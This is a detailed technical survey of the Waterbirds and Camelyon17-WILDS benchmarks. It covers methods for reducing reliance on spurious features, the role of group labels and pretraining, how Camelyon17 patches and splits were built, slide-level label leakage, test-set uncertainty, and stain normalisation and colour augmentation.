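Training can also balance the bird types alone, which requires no background labels. This leaves 95% of each type on its matching background, so the shortcut stays as strong as before. But it removes the advantage of guessing "landbird", a bias that particularly hurts waterbirds on land. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 86.1% by reweighting the two classes and 82.4% by subsampling them. However, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that the benefit of drawing the smaller class more often, or giving it a higher weight, can vanish as training continues.

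### Just Train Twice

The early-stopped ERM network in the 2019 experiment misclassified almost all of the images in its worst group. Liu and colleagues use errors like these to find the conflicting images without background labels. They train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs and collect the training images it gets wrong. They then train a new network on the full training set, with the collected images repeated many times.

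If the first stage is too short, the network makes too many kinds of error, and if it is too long, the network memorises the exceptions and the list of errors shrinks. On Waterbirds, between 40 and 60 epochs worked well. The second network reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 72.6% for the ERM baseline.

The list of errors contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of it. The reported rates imply that the list held roughly 260 images, about half of them waterbirds on water, whose background matches their type. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassified these because waterbirds are rare in the training data. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the list, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. Just Train Twice thus corrects the imbalance between bird types as well as the one between backgrounds.

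Another experiment replaced every image on the first network's error list with a random image from the same group, keeping the number from each group the same. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%, so the specific images on the list seem to matter little beyond the group they come from. This makes Just Train Twice a rough substitute for reweighting by group that uses the first network's errors in place of the missing group labels.

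Keeping the list fixed also matters. When Liu and colleagues drew up a new list every 10 epochs from the second network's current errors, accuracy dropped to 77.1%. With a new list every 50 epochs, it was 88.6%. A related method that always trains on the images with the highest current loss reached 75.9%. The share of waterbirds on land among those images swung between 1% and 10%, so training never emphasized these birds for long.

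Just Train Twice beat ERM by 14 points in its own paper, but by almost nothing in the comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, where it scored 85.6% and ERM scored 85.5%. The gap shrank because ERM scored much higher in that comparison, while Just Train Twice scored about the same in both studies.

### Retraining only the last layer

An image network such as ResNet-50 has two parts. All the layers except the last turn the image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* examines which part causes a network to rely on the background.

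Deep feature reweighting starts with ordinary ERM on the skewed training set. It then freezes all but the last layer, which it replaces with a new one trained on images in which all four groups are equally common. For Waterbirds, these images come from the validation set, which has at least 133 per group, enough for a balanced set of 532. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. The method fits this layer ten times on different balanced samples and averages the weights.

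Retraining only the model's last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The features had not changed, so they must already have held enough information about the bird to reach the higher worst-group score. The original last layer had given the background too much weight.

Tests on plain grey backgrounds support the same conclusion. The researchers generated versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, trained a network on each with ERM, and tested each network on ordinary scenes and on the same birds against uniform grey.

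| Training images | Worst group, ordinary scenes | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On a grey background, the networks trained with a strong or even perfect correlation between bird and background did almost as well as the one trained without any. The paper also reports that a network's score for a composite image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose that positive scores mean "waterbird", and that an albatross contributes +2 and a forest −3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as "landbird". On a grey background, the forest's contribution disappears and the classification is correct. A new last layer that halves the background's contribution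 also gives the correct classification, with a total of +0.5.

A low worst-group score does not prove that a network learned the correlation in the training data. The network trained only on grey images could not have learned from Waterbirds that forests go with landbirds, yet it scored just 75.2% on ordinary scenes, about the same as the network trained on the 95% version. Scenery absent from that training was enough to cause errors.

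Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining to find out what group DRO changes. Retraining raised their ERM network's score from 68.9% to 91.1%, while the score of their early-stopped group DRO network fell slightly, from 90.7% to 89.9%. If group DRO had produced better features for recognising birds, it should have kept its lead. Its advantage seems to lie almost entirely in how the last layer weights features that ERM also learns. The same held for reweighting.

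Worst-group accuracy depends on the last layer as well as the features. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) notes that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, can produce drastically different last layers from the same features, some with higher worst-group accuracy than others.

Last-layer retraining still needs images in which bird and background conflict, as do methods that balance groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trained models with a range of methods, with and without the 240 conflicting images. When those images were included, many methods clearly outperformed ERM. Group DRO, for instance, reached 82.2% accuracy on the worst group with them and 27.6% without them.

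### What the group labels contribute

The methods use different amounts of information about the groups, which makes their scores hard to compare directly. Some need background labels for all the training images. Just Train Twice needs them only for the validation images, which it uses to choose its settings. Deep feature reweighting trains on the validation images themselves.

| Method (ResNet-50) | Group labels in training set | Use of group labels in validation set | Worst-group accuracy |
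|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (Youbi Idrissi and colleagues) | No | Choosing settings | 85.5% |
| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | No | Choosing settings | 86.7% |
| Subsampling by group (Youbi Idrissi and colleagues) | Yes | Choosing settings | 89.1% |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | Yes | Choosing settings | 91.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting (*Last Layer Re-Training*) | No | Choosing settings and fitting the last layer | 92.9% |

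Group labels in the training set seem to raise the score by only a few points. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget, and the best method without group labels scored 86.1%, compared with 89.1% for the best method with them.

Group labels matter far more in the validation set than in the training set, because they allow settings to be chosen by worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for Just Train Twice and from 78.0% to 44.1% for Learning from Failure, a related two-network method. Average accuracy favoured longer training and weaker penalties, which make these methods ineffective. The problem remains for group DRO, which uses group labels in training. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that selecting by average accuracy lowered its worst-group accuracy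 by 14.9 points, averaged over four datasets, compared with 15.6 points for standard training (ERM).

A small number of labelled validation images can be enough. Liu and colleagues got 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 120 images, and 76.0% with a twentieth. The first result probably involved some luck, because a tenth of the set has about 13 waterbirds on land, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by nearly 8 points.

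Deep feature reweighting benefits more from the same group labels because the validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. The deep feature reweighting paper argues that anyone who has group labels should train on them, not just use them to pick settings. This is sensible advice for practitioners, but it makes the comparison with group DRO and Just Train Twice less fair, because those methods never trained on the validation images. In the paper's experiments, refitting the last layer on held-out images also worked considerably better than refitting it on training images.

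*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) tried to avoid using most of these labels. It refits the last layer on data with equal numbers from each class and ignores the groups. Averaged over four datasets, this gave 94% of the worst-group accuracy of deep feature reweighting, compared with 76% without class balancing. For Waterbirds, the result depends on which data is used for refitting. In the validation set, each bird type appears equally often on land and water backgrounds, so balancing the two bird types also balances the four groups. Refitting on that set therefore benefits from the group labels that Sagawa and colleagues used to construct it, even if the method never uses those labels directly.

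*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) trains methods described as needing no group labels for a fixed 100 epochs on Waterbirds and scores the final network. It allows the best epoch to be chosen by worst-group validation accuracy only for methods marked as using group labels. This prevents the labels from improving the score of a method that is meant to work without them. Every method also gets the same optimiser settings, though a fixed training recipe may suit some methods better than others.

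### What pretraining contributes

The networks in these comparisons had already been trained on many other photographs before they were trained on Waterbirds. To measure how much that matters, Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50, kept its ImageNet parameters, and fitted only a new last layer on the balanced validation images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they trained the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the new last layer.

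The success of last-layer retraining shows that a network trained by ERM on Waterbirds contains good bird features, but most of them were there before that training began. When Izmailov and colleagues started from random parameters, the network was not competitive on Waterbirds. Results on this dataset alone therefore don't show that ERM learns the relevant feature whenever a shortcut is available.

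Experiments on networks without pretraining give some support to the broader claim. *Last Layer Re-Training* stacked two small images, an easy one such as a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder one such as a car or truck, and made the easy one the misleading cue. When the cue matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could still recover the harder feature with high accuracy. When the cue matched the label in every training image, this still worked if the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well for cars and trucks.

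Izmailov and colleagues also trained 78 combinations of network and pretraining on Waterbirds with ERM. Many scored near 20% on the worst group, whatever their average accuracy. After last-layer retraining, networks with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy too. The best was ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained first on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and then on standard ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with ERM and 97.2% after last-layer retraining.

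ConvNeXt's ERM score is 20 points above the ResNet-50's, with no group labels in training. Changing the network and pretraining data raised the score nearly as much as group DRO did. Earlier work had reached 89.3% with a vision transformer and attributed the gain to the transformer design. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so that design is probably not the main reason. Izmailov and colleagues found no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

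In *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, one method scored 87.7% with an 18-layer ResNet, 89.0% with ResNet-50 and 93.6% with a very large vision transformer. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) fitted a logistic regression to frozen features from MobileNetV3-small, a network designed for phones. The resulting classifier correctly labelled 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land. A good score with frozen pretrained features therefore requires a strong network, and probably also a last layer fitted on balanced groups.

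Izmailov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-22k's classes include many of the Waterbirds species. Pretraining on it therefore teaches a network to tell many of these birds apart, using labels more detailed than "waterbird" and "landbird". A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k scored 94% when its features were not trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when they were. The researchers concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

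Shared photographs are a more serious problem than shared species. The download page for CUB, the a dataset that supplies the birds, carries a warning that some CUB images also appear in ImageNet and that the CUB test set may overlap with pretraining data. A network could therefore have trained on the same photograph that a test bird was cut from. Izmailov and colleagues do not measure this overlap, so it is unclear how much it contributes to the high scores.

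### How much room is left

Experiments with regenerated data suggest roughly how high ResNet-50 can score. ERM scored 91.9% on the worst group when the training images had no correlation between bird type and background, and a network trained and tested on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. Group DRO (91.4%) and deep feature reweighting (92.9%) already score close to or within this range. Most of the remaining errors probably come from difficulty recognising the birds, which removing the influence of the background can't fix.

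Larger networks have scored higher by recognising birds better. Izmailov and colleagues reported the highest score here, 97.2%, in 2022, which leaves about 18 errors in a group of 642 test images. Two years later, *UnLearning from Experience* still presented 93.6% as the best worst-group accuracy of any current approach, although its method, unlike that of Izmailov and colleagues, did not train on the validation images.

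A score of 97.2% is also higher than a person who identified every bird correctly would get, because about 44 images in each of the two waterbird groups show land birds mislabelled as waterbirds. A classifier with that score makes at most 18 errors in each group, so it must have labelled more than half of these land birds as waterbirds.

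## How Camelyon17-WILDS is built

### The CAMELYON17 challenge

The slides come from CAMELYON17, a 2017 competition for software that finds breast cancer in lymph nodes. Litjens and colleagues supplied 1,000 whole-slide images, 200 from each of five Dutch centres. One of the five is a regional pathology laboratory, but WILDS calls them all hospitals.

Most sentinel lymph nodes contain no cancer, so a random sample would have needed far more slides to include enough tumours. Litjens and colleagues therefore selected slides by the size of the tumour deposit in the original pathology report. Pathologists call a deposit larger than 2 mm a macro-metastasis, one between 0.2 and 2 mm a micro-metastasis, and anything smaller isolated tumour cells. Of the 500 slides released for training, 323 had no tumour, 85 had a macro-metastasis, 57 had nothing larger than a micro-metastasis, and 35 had only isolated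 tumour cells.

The competitors' software had to assign each patient one of five stages, based on five slides. The lowest stage means no tumour cells, and the highest means cancer in at least four lymph nodes, with at least one deposit larger than 2 mm. Bándi, Geessink and colleagues (2018) explain in *From Detection of Individual Metastases to Classification of Lymph Node Status* that these patients were artificial. The organisers grouped slides from five different people treated at the same centre, because they could not find enough real patients at every stage in every centre.

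They scored the software with a weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared distance, in stages, between the software's answer and the correct one, and $D_e$ is the average that chance agreement would give. A perfect score is 1, and chance gives 0. Squaring makes an error of four stages count 16 times as much as an error of one. The best entry reached 0.89.

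Each centre contributed 20 artificial patients to the training set and 20 to the test set. The software had therefore trained on slides from every centre in the test, so the competition did not measure how well it would work at a new centre. Koh and colleagues changed this, among other things, when they built Camelyon17-WILDS from the same slides.

| | CAMELYON17 | Camelyon17-WILDS |
|---|---|---|
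| What the software classifies | A patient with five slides | A patch of 96 by 96 pixels |
| Possible answers | Five stages | Tumour or normal |
| Metric | Weighted kappa | Average accuracy |
| Slides for training | 500 | 30 |
| Slides for the final test | 500 | 10 |
| Hospitals in the final test | The same five as in training | One, absent from training |

Koh and colleagues simplified the task partly so that researchers without pathology experience could use it. A whole-slide image is too large for an ordinary image network, and scoring a slide also requires a way to combine the results from thousands of patches.

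### From slides to patches

Labelling a patch requires knowing where the tumour is on the slide. Only 50 of the 1,000 slides, ten from each hospital, come with that information. Five observers traced the edges of the tumours on these slides, and a second person checked each tracing. Where possible, they compared the slide with a neighbouring slice of tissue stained for the protein cytokeratin, because the stain makes small tumour deposits much easier to see.

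A whole-slide image file contains copies of the same image at several resolutions. Koh and colleagues used the copy with the third-highest resolution, which is a quarter of the full image's width and height. In this copy, one pixel spans about a thousandth of a millimetre, and a patch is a little under 0.1 mm wide.

They laid a grid of overlapping patches over each slide, moving 32 pixels at a time. According to Bándi and colleagues, a slide measures roughly 100,000 by 200,000 pixels at full resolution, which leaves room for about 1.2 million patches at the reduced one, many of them on bare glass. (Koh and colleagues give a full size of 10,000 by 20,000 pixels, but this is probably a slip. A slide of that size would have room for only about 12,000 patches, including the bare glass, yet the 30 training slides supplied an average of 11,200 each.)

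A patch's label depends only on its central square of 32 by 32 pixels. The label is "tumour" if the square contains at least one pixel inside a tumour outline, and "normal" if it contains no such pixels and at least 20% of it is normal tissue. Koh and colleagues discarded all other patches. They distinguished tissue from glass with Otsu thresholding, a standard method for finding the brightness level that best divides an image into two classes.

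The central square covers one ninth of the patch. The rest gives the classifier some context but does not affect the label, so a "normal" patch can contain tumour near its edge. Neighbouring patches share two thirds of their pixels, yet at the edge of a tumour one can be labelled "tumour" and the other "normal". The label may then depend on exactly where an observer drew the tumour's outline, and even a very good classifier will get some of these patches wrong.

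The outlines are also incomplete. According to CAMELYON17's *Downloading the data set* page, the observers outlined every macro- and micro-metastasis but not every group of isolated tumour cells. Some patches labelled "normal" may therefore have tumour cells in the centre. Such patches are probably few, because the groups are so small. A round deposit 0.2 mm across touches about 50 central squares, while one 2 mm across touches about 3,500.

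For the same reason, a slide with one large deposit supplies far more tumour patches than a slide with several small ones. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a classifier recognises tissue from large deposits, and the small deposits that pathologists are most likely to miss have little effect on the score.

### Balancing tumour and normal patches

About 95% of the patches on a typical slide are normal. A classifier that always predicted "normal" would be right on nearly all of them, so average accuracy would be a poor metric. Koh and colleagues kept almost all the tumour patches and randomly sampled the normal ones so that each hospital had equal numbers of both in each split. The validation hospital has 17,452 patches of each kind, and the test hospital has 42,527.

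The number of patches from a hospital therefore depends on how much tumour its ten slides contained. The test hospital has almost two and a half times as many patches as the validation hospital because its slides contained more tumour. Balancing the classes also makes tumour about ten times as common as on a typical slide, which matters to anyone using the scores as a guide to clinical use.

Because of the balancing, a classifier that recognised only the hospital would do no better than chance at predicting the label. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background is a strong clue to the label.

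The group-balancing methods that work on Waterbirds therefore have little to correct. If each combination of hospital and label is a group, Camelyon17-WILDS has six training groups, and the two groups from each hospital are the same size. Reweighting could still give the three hospitals equal influence, but hospital and label are already uncorrelated.

### The four splits

| Split | Source | Slides | Patches |
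|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three hospitals | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same three hospitals | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | A fourth hospital | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth hospital | 10 | 85,054 |

Papers number the hospitals differently. The data files use 0 to 4, with hospitals 0, 3 and 4 for training, 1 for validation and 2 for testing. Other descriptions use 1 to 5, in the order of the table. Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, found no authoritative key linking the numbers in the files to the hospitals' names.

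Koh and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by choosing the hospital whose patches looked the most different from the others'. A model might well have scored higher if they had picked another of the five, so its test score is not an estimate of its accuracy at a typical new hospital. The validation hospital looks less unusual than the test hospital, so it is an uncertain guide for model selection.

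Camelyon17-WILDS has no in-distribution (ID) test set, which would consist of randomly chosen patches from slides whose other patches were in the training data. Koh and colleagues left it out because a model would not face this task in practice. A pathologist who outlines the tumours on a slide labels all its patches at once, so nobody would need a model to label a random tenth of them.

The ID validation set has this structure. It contains almost exactly a tenth of the patches from the training hospitals, and they come from the same slides as the training patches. The overlap between patches makes the validation and training sets even more alike. A validation patch well inside a large tumour overlaps 24 others. If the split was random, about nine in ten of those are in the training set, so nearly all of the validation patch's pixels also appear in training.

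High accuracy on the ID validation set is therefore weak evidence that a model would do well on new patients, even at the training hospitals. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026), a comparison of pathology foundation models, also split each hospital's patches at random and treated the resulting in-distribution scores as an upper bound. The difference between ID validation and test accuracy reflects both a new hospital and new slides, so it probably overstates the effect of the new hospital.

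### Slides can still give away the label

Each hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, but individual slides do not. Koyun found that each hospital's tumour patches are concentrated in two or three of its roughly ten slides. When he tried to divide the data without splitting any slide, the proportion of tumour patches ranged from 0.1% to 83%. At one hospital, it was 5.8% in the training portion and 81% in the test portion.

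Siddique and colleagues had the same problem when they split the patches from the three training hospitals by patient. Tumour patches made up 54% of their training set but 24% of the 40,004 patches from the three patients they held out for an internal test.

If a slide had more tumour patches than normal ones, Koh and colleagues discarded tumour patches until the numbers were equal. This affected only one slide. They then sampled the normal patches, which removed most of them from every slide, so the slides with large tumours ended up with far more tumour patches than normal ones.

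The appearance of a slide can therefore predict the label, even though the hospital cannot. Suppose a hospital has ten slides, with 5,000 tumour patches divided between two of them and 5,000 normal patches spread evenly over all ten. A classifier could recognise the two slides, perhaps by a slightly darker stain, and label every patch on them as tumour and every other patch as normal. Without learning anything about what tumour looks like, it would correctly classify all 5,000 tumour patches and the 4,000 normal patches on the other eight slides, for an accuracy of 90%.

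This classifier would also score about 90% on the ID validation set, because those patches come from the same slides as the training patches. Its rule would be useless on unseen slides from a new hospital, so only the OOD sets could reveal the problem.

The benchmark has no equivalent of the Waterbirds groups, so it does not directly measure how much real networks use this shortcut. The data files do record which slide each patch came from, which would let a researcher balance the labels within each slide or keep whole slides out of training. The baseline methods of Koh and colleagues do not use this information.

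### Ten slides in the test set

The 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides, so the scores are less precise than they would be if the patches were independent. With independent patches, the standard error at 90% accuracy would be 0.1 percentage points, less than a tenth of the figure for the smallest Waterbirds test group. But patches from the same slide share a patient, a piece of tissue and a batch of stain, and many overlap, so a model that does badly on one slide is likely to make thousands of similar errors on it.

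Survey statisticians have a formula for this. Let *n* be the number of patches, *m* the number per slide, and ρ the correlation between a model's errors on two patches from the same slide. If all the slides are the same size, the data is worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent patches. The test set has about 8,505 patches per slide. If ρ were 0.01, it would be worth about 990 independent patches, and the standard error at 90% accuracy would be about 1 percentage point. If ρ were 0.1, it would be worth only about 100, with a standard error of 3 points. These values of ρ are illustrative, but they show that even a weak correlation cancels out most of the benefit of having so many patches.

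The slides also hold unequal numbers of patches. For one experiment, Koh and colleagues picked a test slide at random, and it held about 6% of the test patches. Half of the test patches are tumour patches, and if these are as concentrated as Koyun reports, nearly half of the final score depends on how well a model classifies the patches from two or three slides.

Siddique and colleagues measured the uncertainty by resampling whole patients. They drew patients at random from the test hospital, with repeats allowed, kept all the patches from each, and calculated the area under the ROC curve. They repeated this 2,000 times. The area is the probability that the model gives a random tumour patch a higher score than a random normal one. A standard 18-layer ResNet had an area of 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.85. If the patches had been independent, the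 interval would have been less than 0.01 wide.

Comparing two models on the same slides doesn't remove this uncertainty. The researchers' own classifier beat the ResNet by 0.18, with an interval for the difference of 0.11 to 0.43. It is fairly clear that their classifier did better, but not by how much.

Even these intervals are approximate, because the patient numbers in the data do not reliably identify patients. The ten test slides have nine patient numbers, but these refer to the challenge's artificial patients, so two slides with the same number come from different people. Slides with different numbers may also come from the same person, since Bándi and colleagues report that the slides came from only 711 operations.

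The intervals also cover only the variation between patients at one hospital. The test set comes from that hospital alone, so it gives only one example of how a model performs at a hospital it has never seen.

### Two leaderboard tracks

WILDS has a public leaderboard, which Koh and colleagues divided into two tracks for this dataset. The first is for general-purpose training methods. Entrants must start from random parameters and may not use techniques that specifically target colour, such as randomly changing the colours of the training images. The second allows pretrained networks and methods designed for stain variation.

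Without this division, it would be hard to tell why a method scored higher. Many laboratories already know that stain differs between hospitals, and a method designed with that knowledge has an advantage over one that must learn it from three hospitals' data. Pretraining can give a similar advantage, as it did on Waterbirds.

The rules apply only to the leaderboard, so a paper that uses the dataset can fine-tune a pretrained network and compare it with the published ERM baseline, which Koh and colleagues trained from scratch. Part of any improvement would then come from the pretraining. The two results belong on different leaderboard tracks, and a fair comparison would start ERM from the same pretrained parameters.

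Entrants also have to train their model with ten seeds, whereas most other WILDS datasets require three, because test accuracy varies so much between runs. The dataset is convenient for quick experiments because it is a 10-gigabyte download and training takes about two hours on one graphics processor. But the WILDS website advises against developing a method on Camelyon17-WILDS alone because of this variation between seeds.

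### The unlabelled slides

Experts take a long time to outline tumours, but hospitals routinely accumulate slides without outlines. A hospital that wanted to adopt a tumour detector could therefore give its developers plenty of these slides. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added data of this kind in 2021 as part of WILDS 2.0, which they describe in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*.

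The unlabelled data come from 450 slides, 90 from each of the five hospitals, and none of these slides is in the labelled data. From each slide, 6,667 random patches were drawn, except for one slide that had only 5,824 usable patches. This gave 2,999,307 unlabelled patches, with about 1.8 million from the training hospitals and 600,030 each from the validation and test hospitals.

"Unlabelled" means that the patches have no tumour labels. For each hospital, the challenge's training set has exactly 90 slides besides the ten outlined ones. If the unlabelled patches in WILDS 2.0 come from these 90, the challenge had already published the size category of the largest deposit on each slide. WILDS 2.0 does not supply these categories, but a researcher could look them up and give a method more information than the benchmark intends.

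Training on unlabelled patches from the test hospital is unsupervised domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation, because the model learns from that hospital's slides before it is tested there. This is realistic if developers can adjust a model for each hospital before using it, but not if the same model has to work everywhere without changes. Researchers report both kinds of results on the same benchmark, but the WILDS team asks them to state which unlabelled data they used.

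The unlabelled patches also contain a smaller proportion of tumour than the labelled ones. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* describes them as a plain random sample, so its appendix gives the expected share of normal patches as about 95%, compared with 50% in the labelled data. This can cause trouble for methods that try to make a network's features look the same across hospitals. If such a method matches the labelled training patches as a whole, half of which are tumour, to the unlabelled test patches, which are almost all normal, it could remove some of the difference between tumour and normal tissue along with the difference between hospitals.

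## What differs between the hospitals, and how models are made to tolerate it

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, an image network with 121 layers, on Camelyon17-WILDS with ERM. Over ten seeds, it correctly classified an average of 93.2% of patches in the ID validation set and 84.9% at the validation hospital, but only 70.3% at the test hospital.

WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts tested whether the test hospital's patches were simply harder to classify by moving one of its ten slides into the training set and testing on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the difficulty came from the hospital being unfamiliar. The unfamiliar part may have been mainly the hospital's stain and the tint of its scanner, because one slide shows the network both but comes from only one patient, so it adds little information about the hospital's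 patients in general.

### Evidence that colour matters most

Koh and colleagues cite *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (Tellez, Litjens and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that staining is the main source of variation. That study used the 50 outlined slides that later went into Camelyon17-WILDS.

Tellez and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on slides from one hospital, Radboud University Medical Centre, and tested it on the 40 slides from the other four. They trained five networks for each way of altering the images during training. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) at each test hospital. Each of the first four rows adds a kind of random change to those in the row above.

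| Random changes to the training images | Canisius | East Netherlands | Rijnstate | Utrecht | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and mirroring | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| + size, shape, noise and blur | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| + brightness and contrast | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| + amount of each dye | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Greyscale images, rotation and mirroring | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
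| Greyscale images, all changes except dye | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Varying the shapes, focus and brightness did not help on average, but varying the dyes raised the mean from 0.61 to 0.96. Removing colour altogether worked almost as well. A network that sees only greyscale images cannot learn a misleading rule about colour, and on this task it seems to lose little by ignoring it. (Across all four tasks in the study, greyscale did less well, so colour is not useless in general.)

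The network scored 0.18 at Utrecht, where a network that could not tell tumour from normal tissue would score about 0.5. It gave the normal patch the higher score in 82% of pairs, so it must have learned a rule that ranks Utrecht's patches in the wrong order. That rule could be based on colour. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, plotted the colours of tumour and normal patches from the three WILDS training hospitals and found that their averages differ. A network can therefore separate many training patches with a colour threshold, but that threshold may fail or even reverse at a hospital with a different stain.

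The experiment has two limits as evidence for the claim about staining. First, Tellez and colleagues changed only the colours of the images. The dyes, the thickness of the slice and the scanner all affect colour, so the result shows that colour matters but not how much of the difference comes from staining. Second, the area under the curve measures only how well a network ranks patches within a hospital. If a darker stain raised all the scores, the ranking could stay good while the network labelled far too many patches as tumour, which would lower accuracy, the WILDS metric.

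### Scanners, tissue preparation and patients

Tomar, Binder and Kleppe report in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024) that hospitals 0, 3 and 4 used the same scanner, while hospitals 1 and 2 each used a different one. Their hospital numbers probably match those in the WILDS files, because they prepared their data with the WILDS code. If so, all the training images in Camelyon17-WILDS come from one scanner, and the validation and test hospitals each add a new one. The test score would then measure the combined effect of a new hospital and a new scanner, and a method that learns from differences between the training hospitals would have no examples of how scanners differ.

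Scanner differences probably explain only part of the loss of accuracy at new hospitals. Tomar and colleagues trained networks on one hospital at a time and tested them on the other four. With ERM and no colour changes, a network trained on hospital 3 classified only 55.0% of patches correctly, and one trained on hospital 4 only 53.8%, although two of the four test hospitals shared its scanner. A network that was 90% accurate at those two hospitals and no better than chance at the others would average about 70%, if all four counted equally. Unless the networks did much worse than chance on the other scanners, they must also have done poorly at new hospitals that used the familiar one.

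There is little direct evidence about tissue preparation. Fixation can change the texture and shape of tissue as well as its colour, but Tellez and colleagues found no average benefit from stretching and blurring their training images. Differences in texture and shape may matter little here, or artificial stretching may imitate them poorly.

Gao and colleagues argue that the hospitals also differ in features that a classifier should use, because a tumour's appearance is related to the cancer's stage. They point out that most patients at two of the training hospitals had stage pN1 cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had the more advanced pN2. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because CAMELYON17's patients are artificial and their stages reflect the design of the competition at least as much as the people each hospital treats.

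*Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) treats the dataset as pure covariate shift, in which the images look different but the relation between tissue and label stays the same. None of these studies varied the patients while keeping the stain and scanner fixed, so they cannot show how much the patients contribute to the shift.

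### Stain normalisation

Stain normalisation recolours every slide to match a template. Many versions rely on the way dyes absorb light. Let *x* be the fraction of red, green and blue light that passes through a point on the slide. Its negative logarithm is roughly proportional to the amount of dye, so

$$-\log x = S M$$

where *S* holds the amount of each dye at that point and *M* holds the colour of each dye. Macenko normalisation, a widely used method, estimates *M* from the image itself. It then keeps *S*, which carries the structure of the tissue, and replaces *M* with the dye colours of the template.

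Macenko normalisation assumes that hospitals differ in the colours of their dyes and that software can estimate those colours correctly. It needs no labels from the new hospital. In the single-hospital experiments of Tomar and colleagues, it raised average accuracy from 62.4% to 73.3%. When they varied the colours at random during training, however, adding normalisation lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 82.4%.

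Tellez and colleagues also got their best overall results without normalisation. They tried two classical methods, including Macenko's, and neither beat greyscale images across their four tasks. They suggest that these methods can hide useful features.

They had more success training a neural network to undo colour changes. They recoloured patches drastically, sometimes almost to grey, and had the network restore the originals. To do this, it had to learn which colour each kind of tissue normally has at Radboud, and it could then recolour patches from other hospitals to match. When rotation and mirroring were the only augmentation, this raised the mean area on the four lymph-node test sets from 0.64 to 0.94.

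Normalisation also takes time on every new slide. For an image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, the fastest method in the study took 22 minutes and the slowest more than three and a half hours. Random colour changes add time only during training.

### Random changes of colour

Colour augmentation takes the opposite approach. It shows the network each kind of tissue in many colours, so that no particular shade remains a reliable clue to the label. The version that Gao and colleagues used, stain colour jitter, starts from the same equation as Macenko normalisation but with a fixed *M*. It changes the amounts of dye at random and converts the result back into an image:

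$$S' = \alpha S + \beta \qquad\qquad x' = e^{-S' M}$$

The software draws α from the range 1 − σ to 1 + σ, and β from −σ to σ. With σ = 0.1, a point with 0.8 units of haematoxylin ends up with 0.62 to 0.98 units. The cells' shapes and the label don't change.

Gao and colleagues compared this with other methods on the standard WILDS split. They trained a DenseNet-121 from random parameters with 20 seeds per method, and selected models using the validation hospital.

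| Method | ID validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one patch into another) | 84.7% | 60.9% |
| MixUp (blends two patches) | 86.9% | 69.4% |
| RandAugment (random general-purpose image changes) | 94.9% | 75.3% |
| Stain colour jitter | 96.7% | 90.5% |

Stain colour jitter cut the gap between the two scores by about three quarters, from 24.1 to 6.2 points. It also raised accuracy at the training hospitals, which suggests that relying on colour was causing errors there too. Methods that try to make a network's features alike across hospitals, such as CORAL, did no better than ERM.

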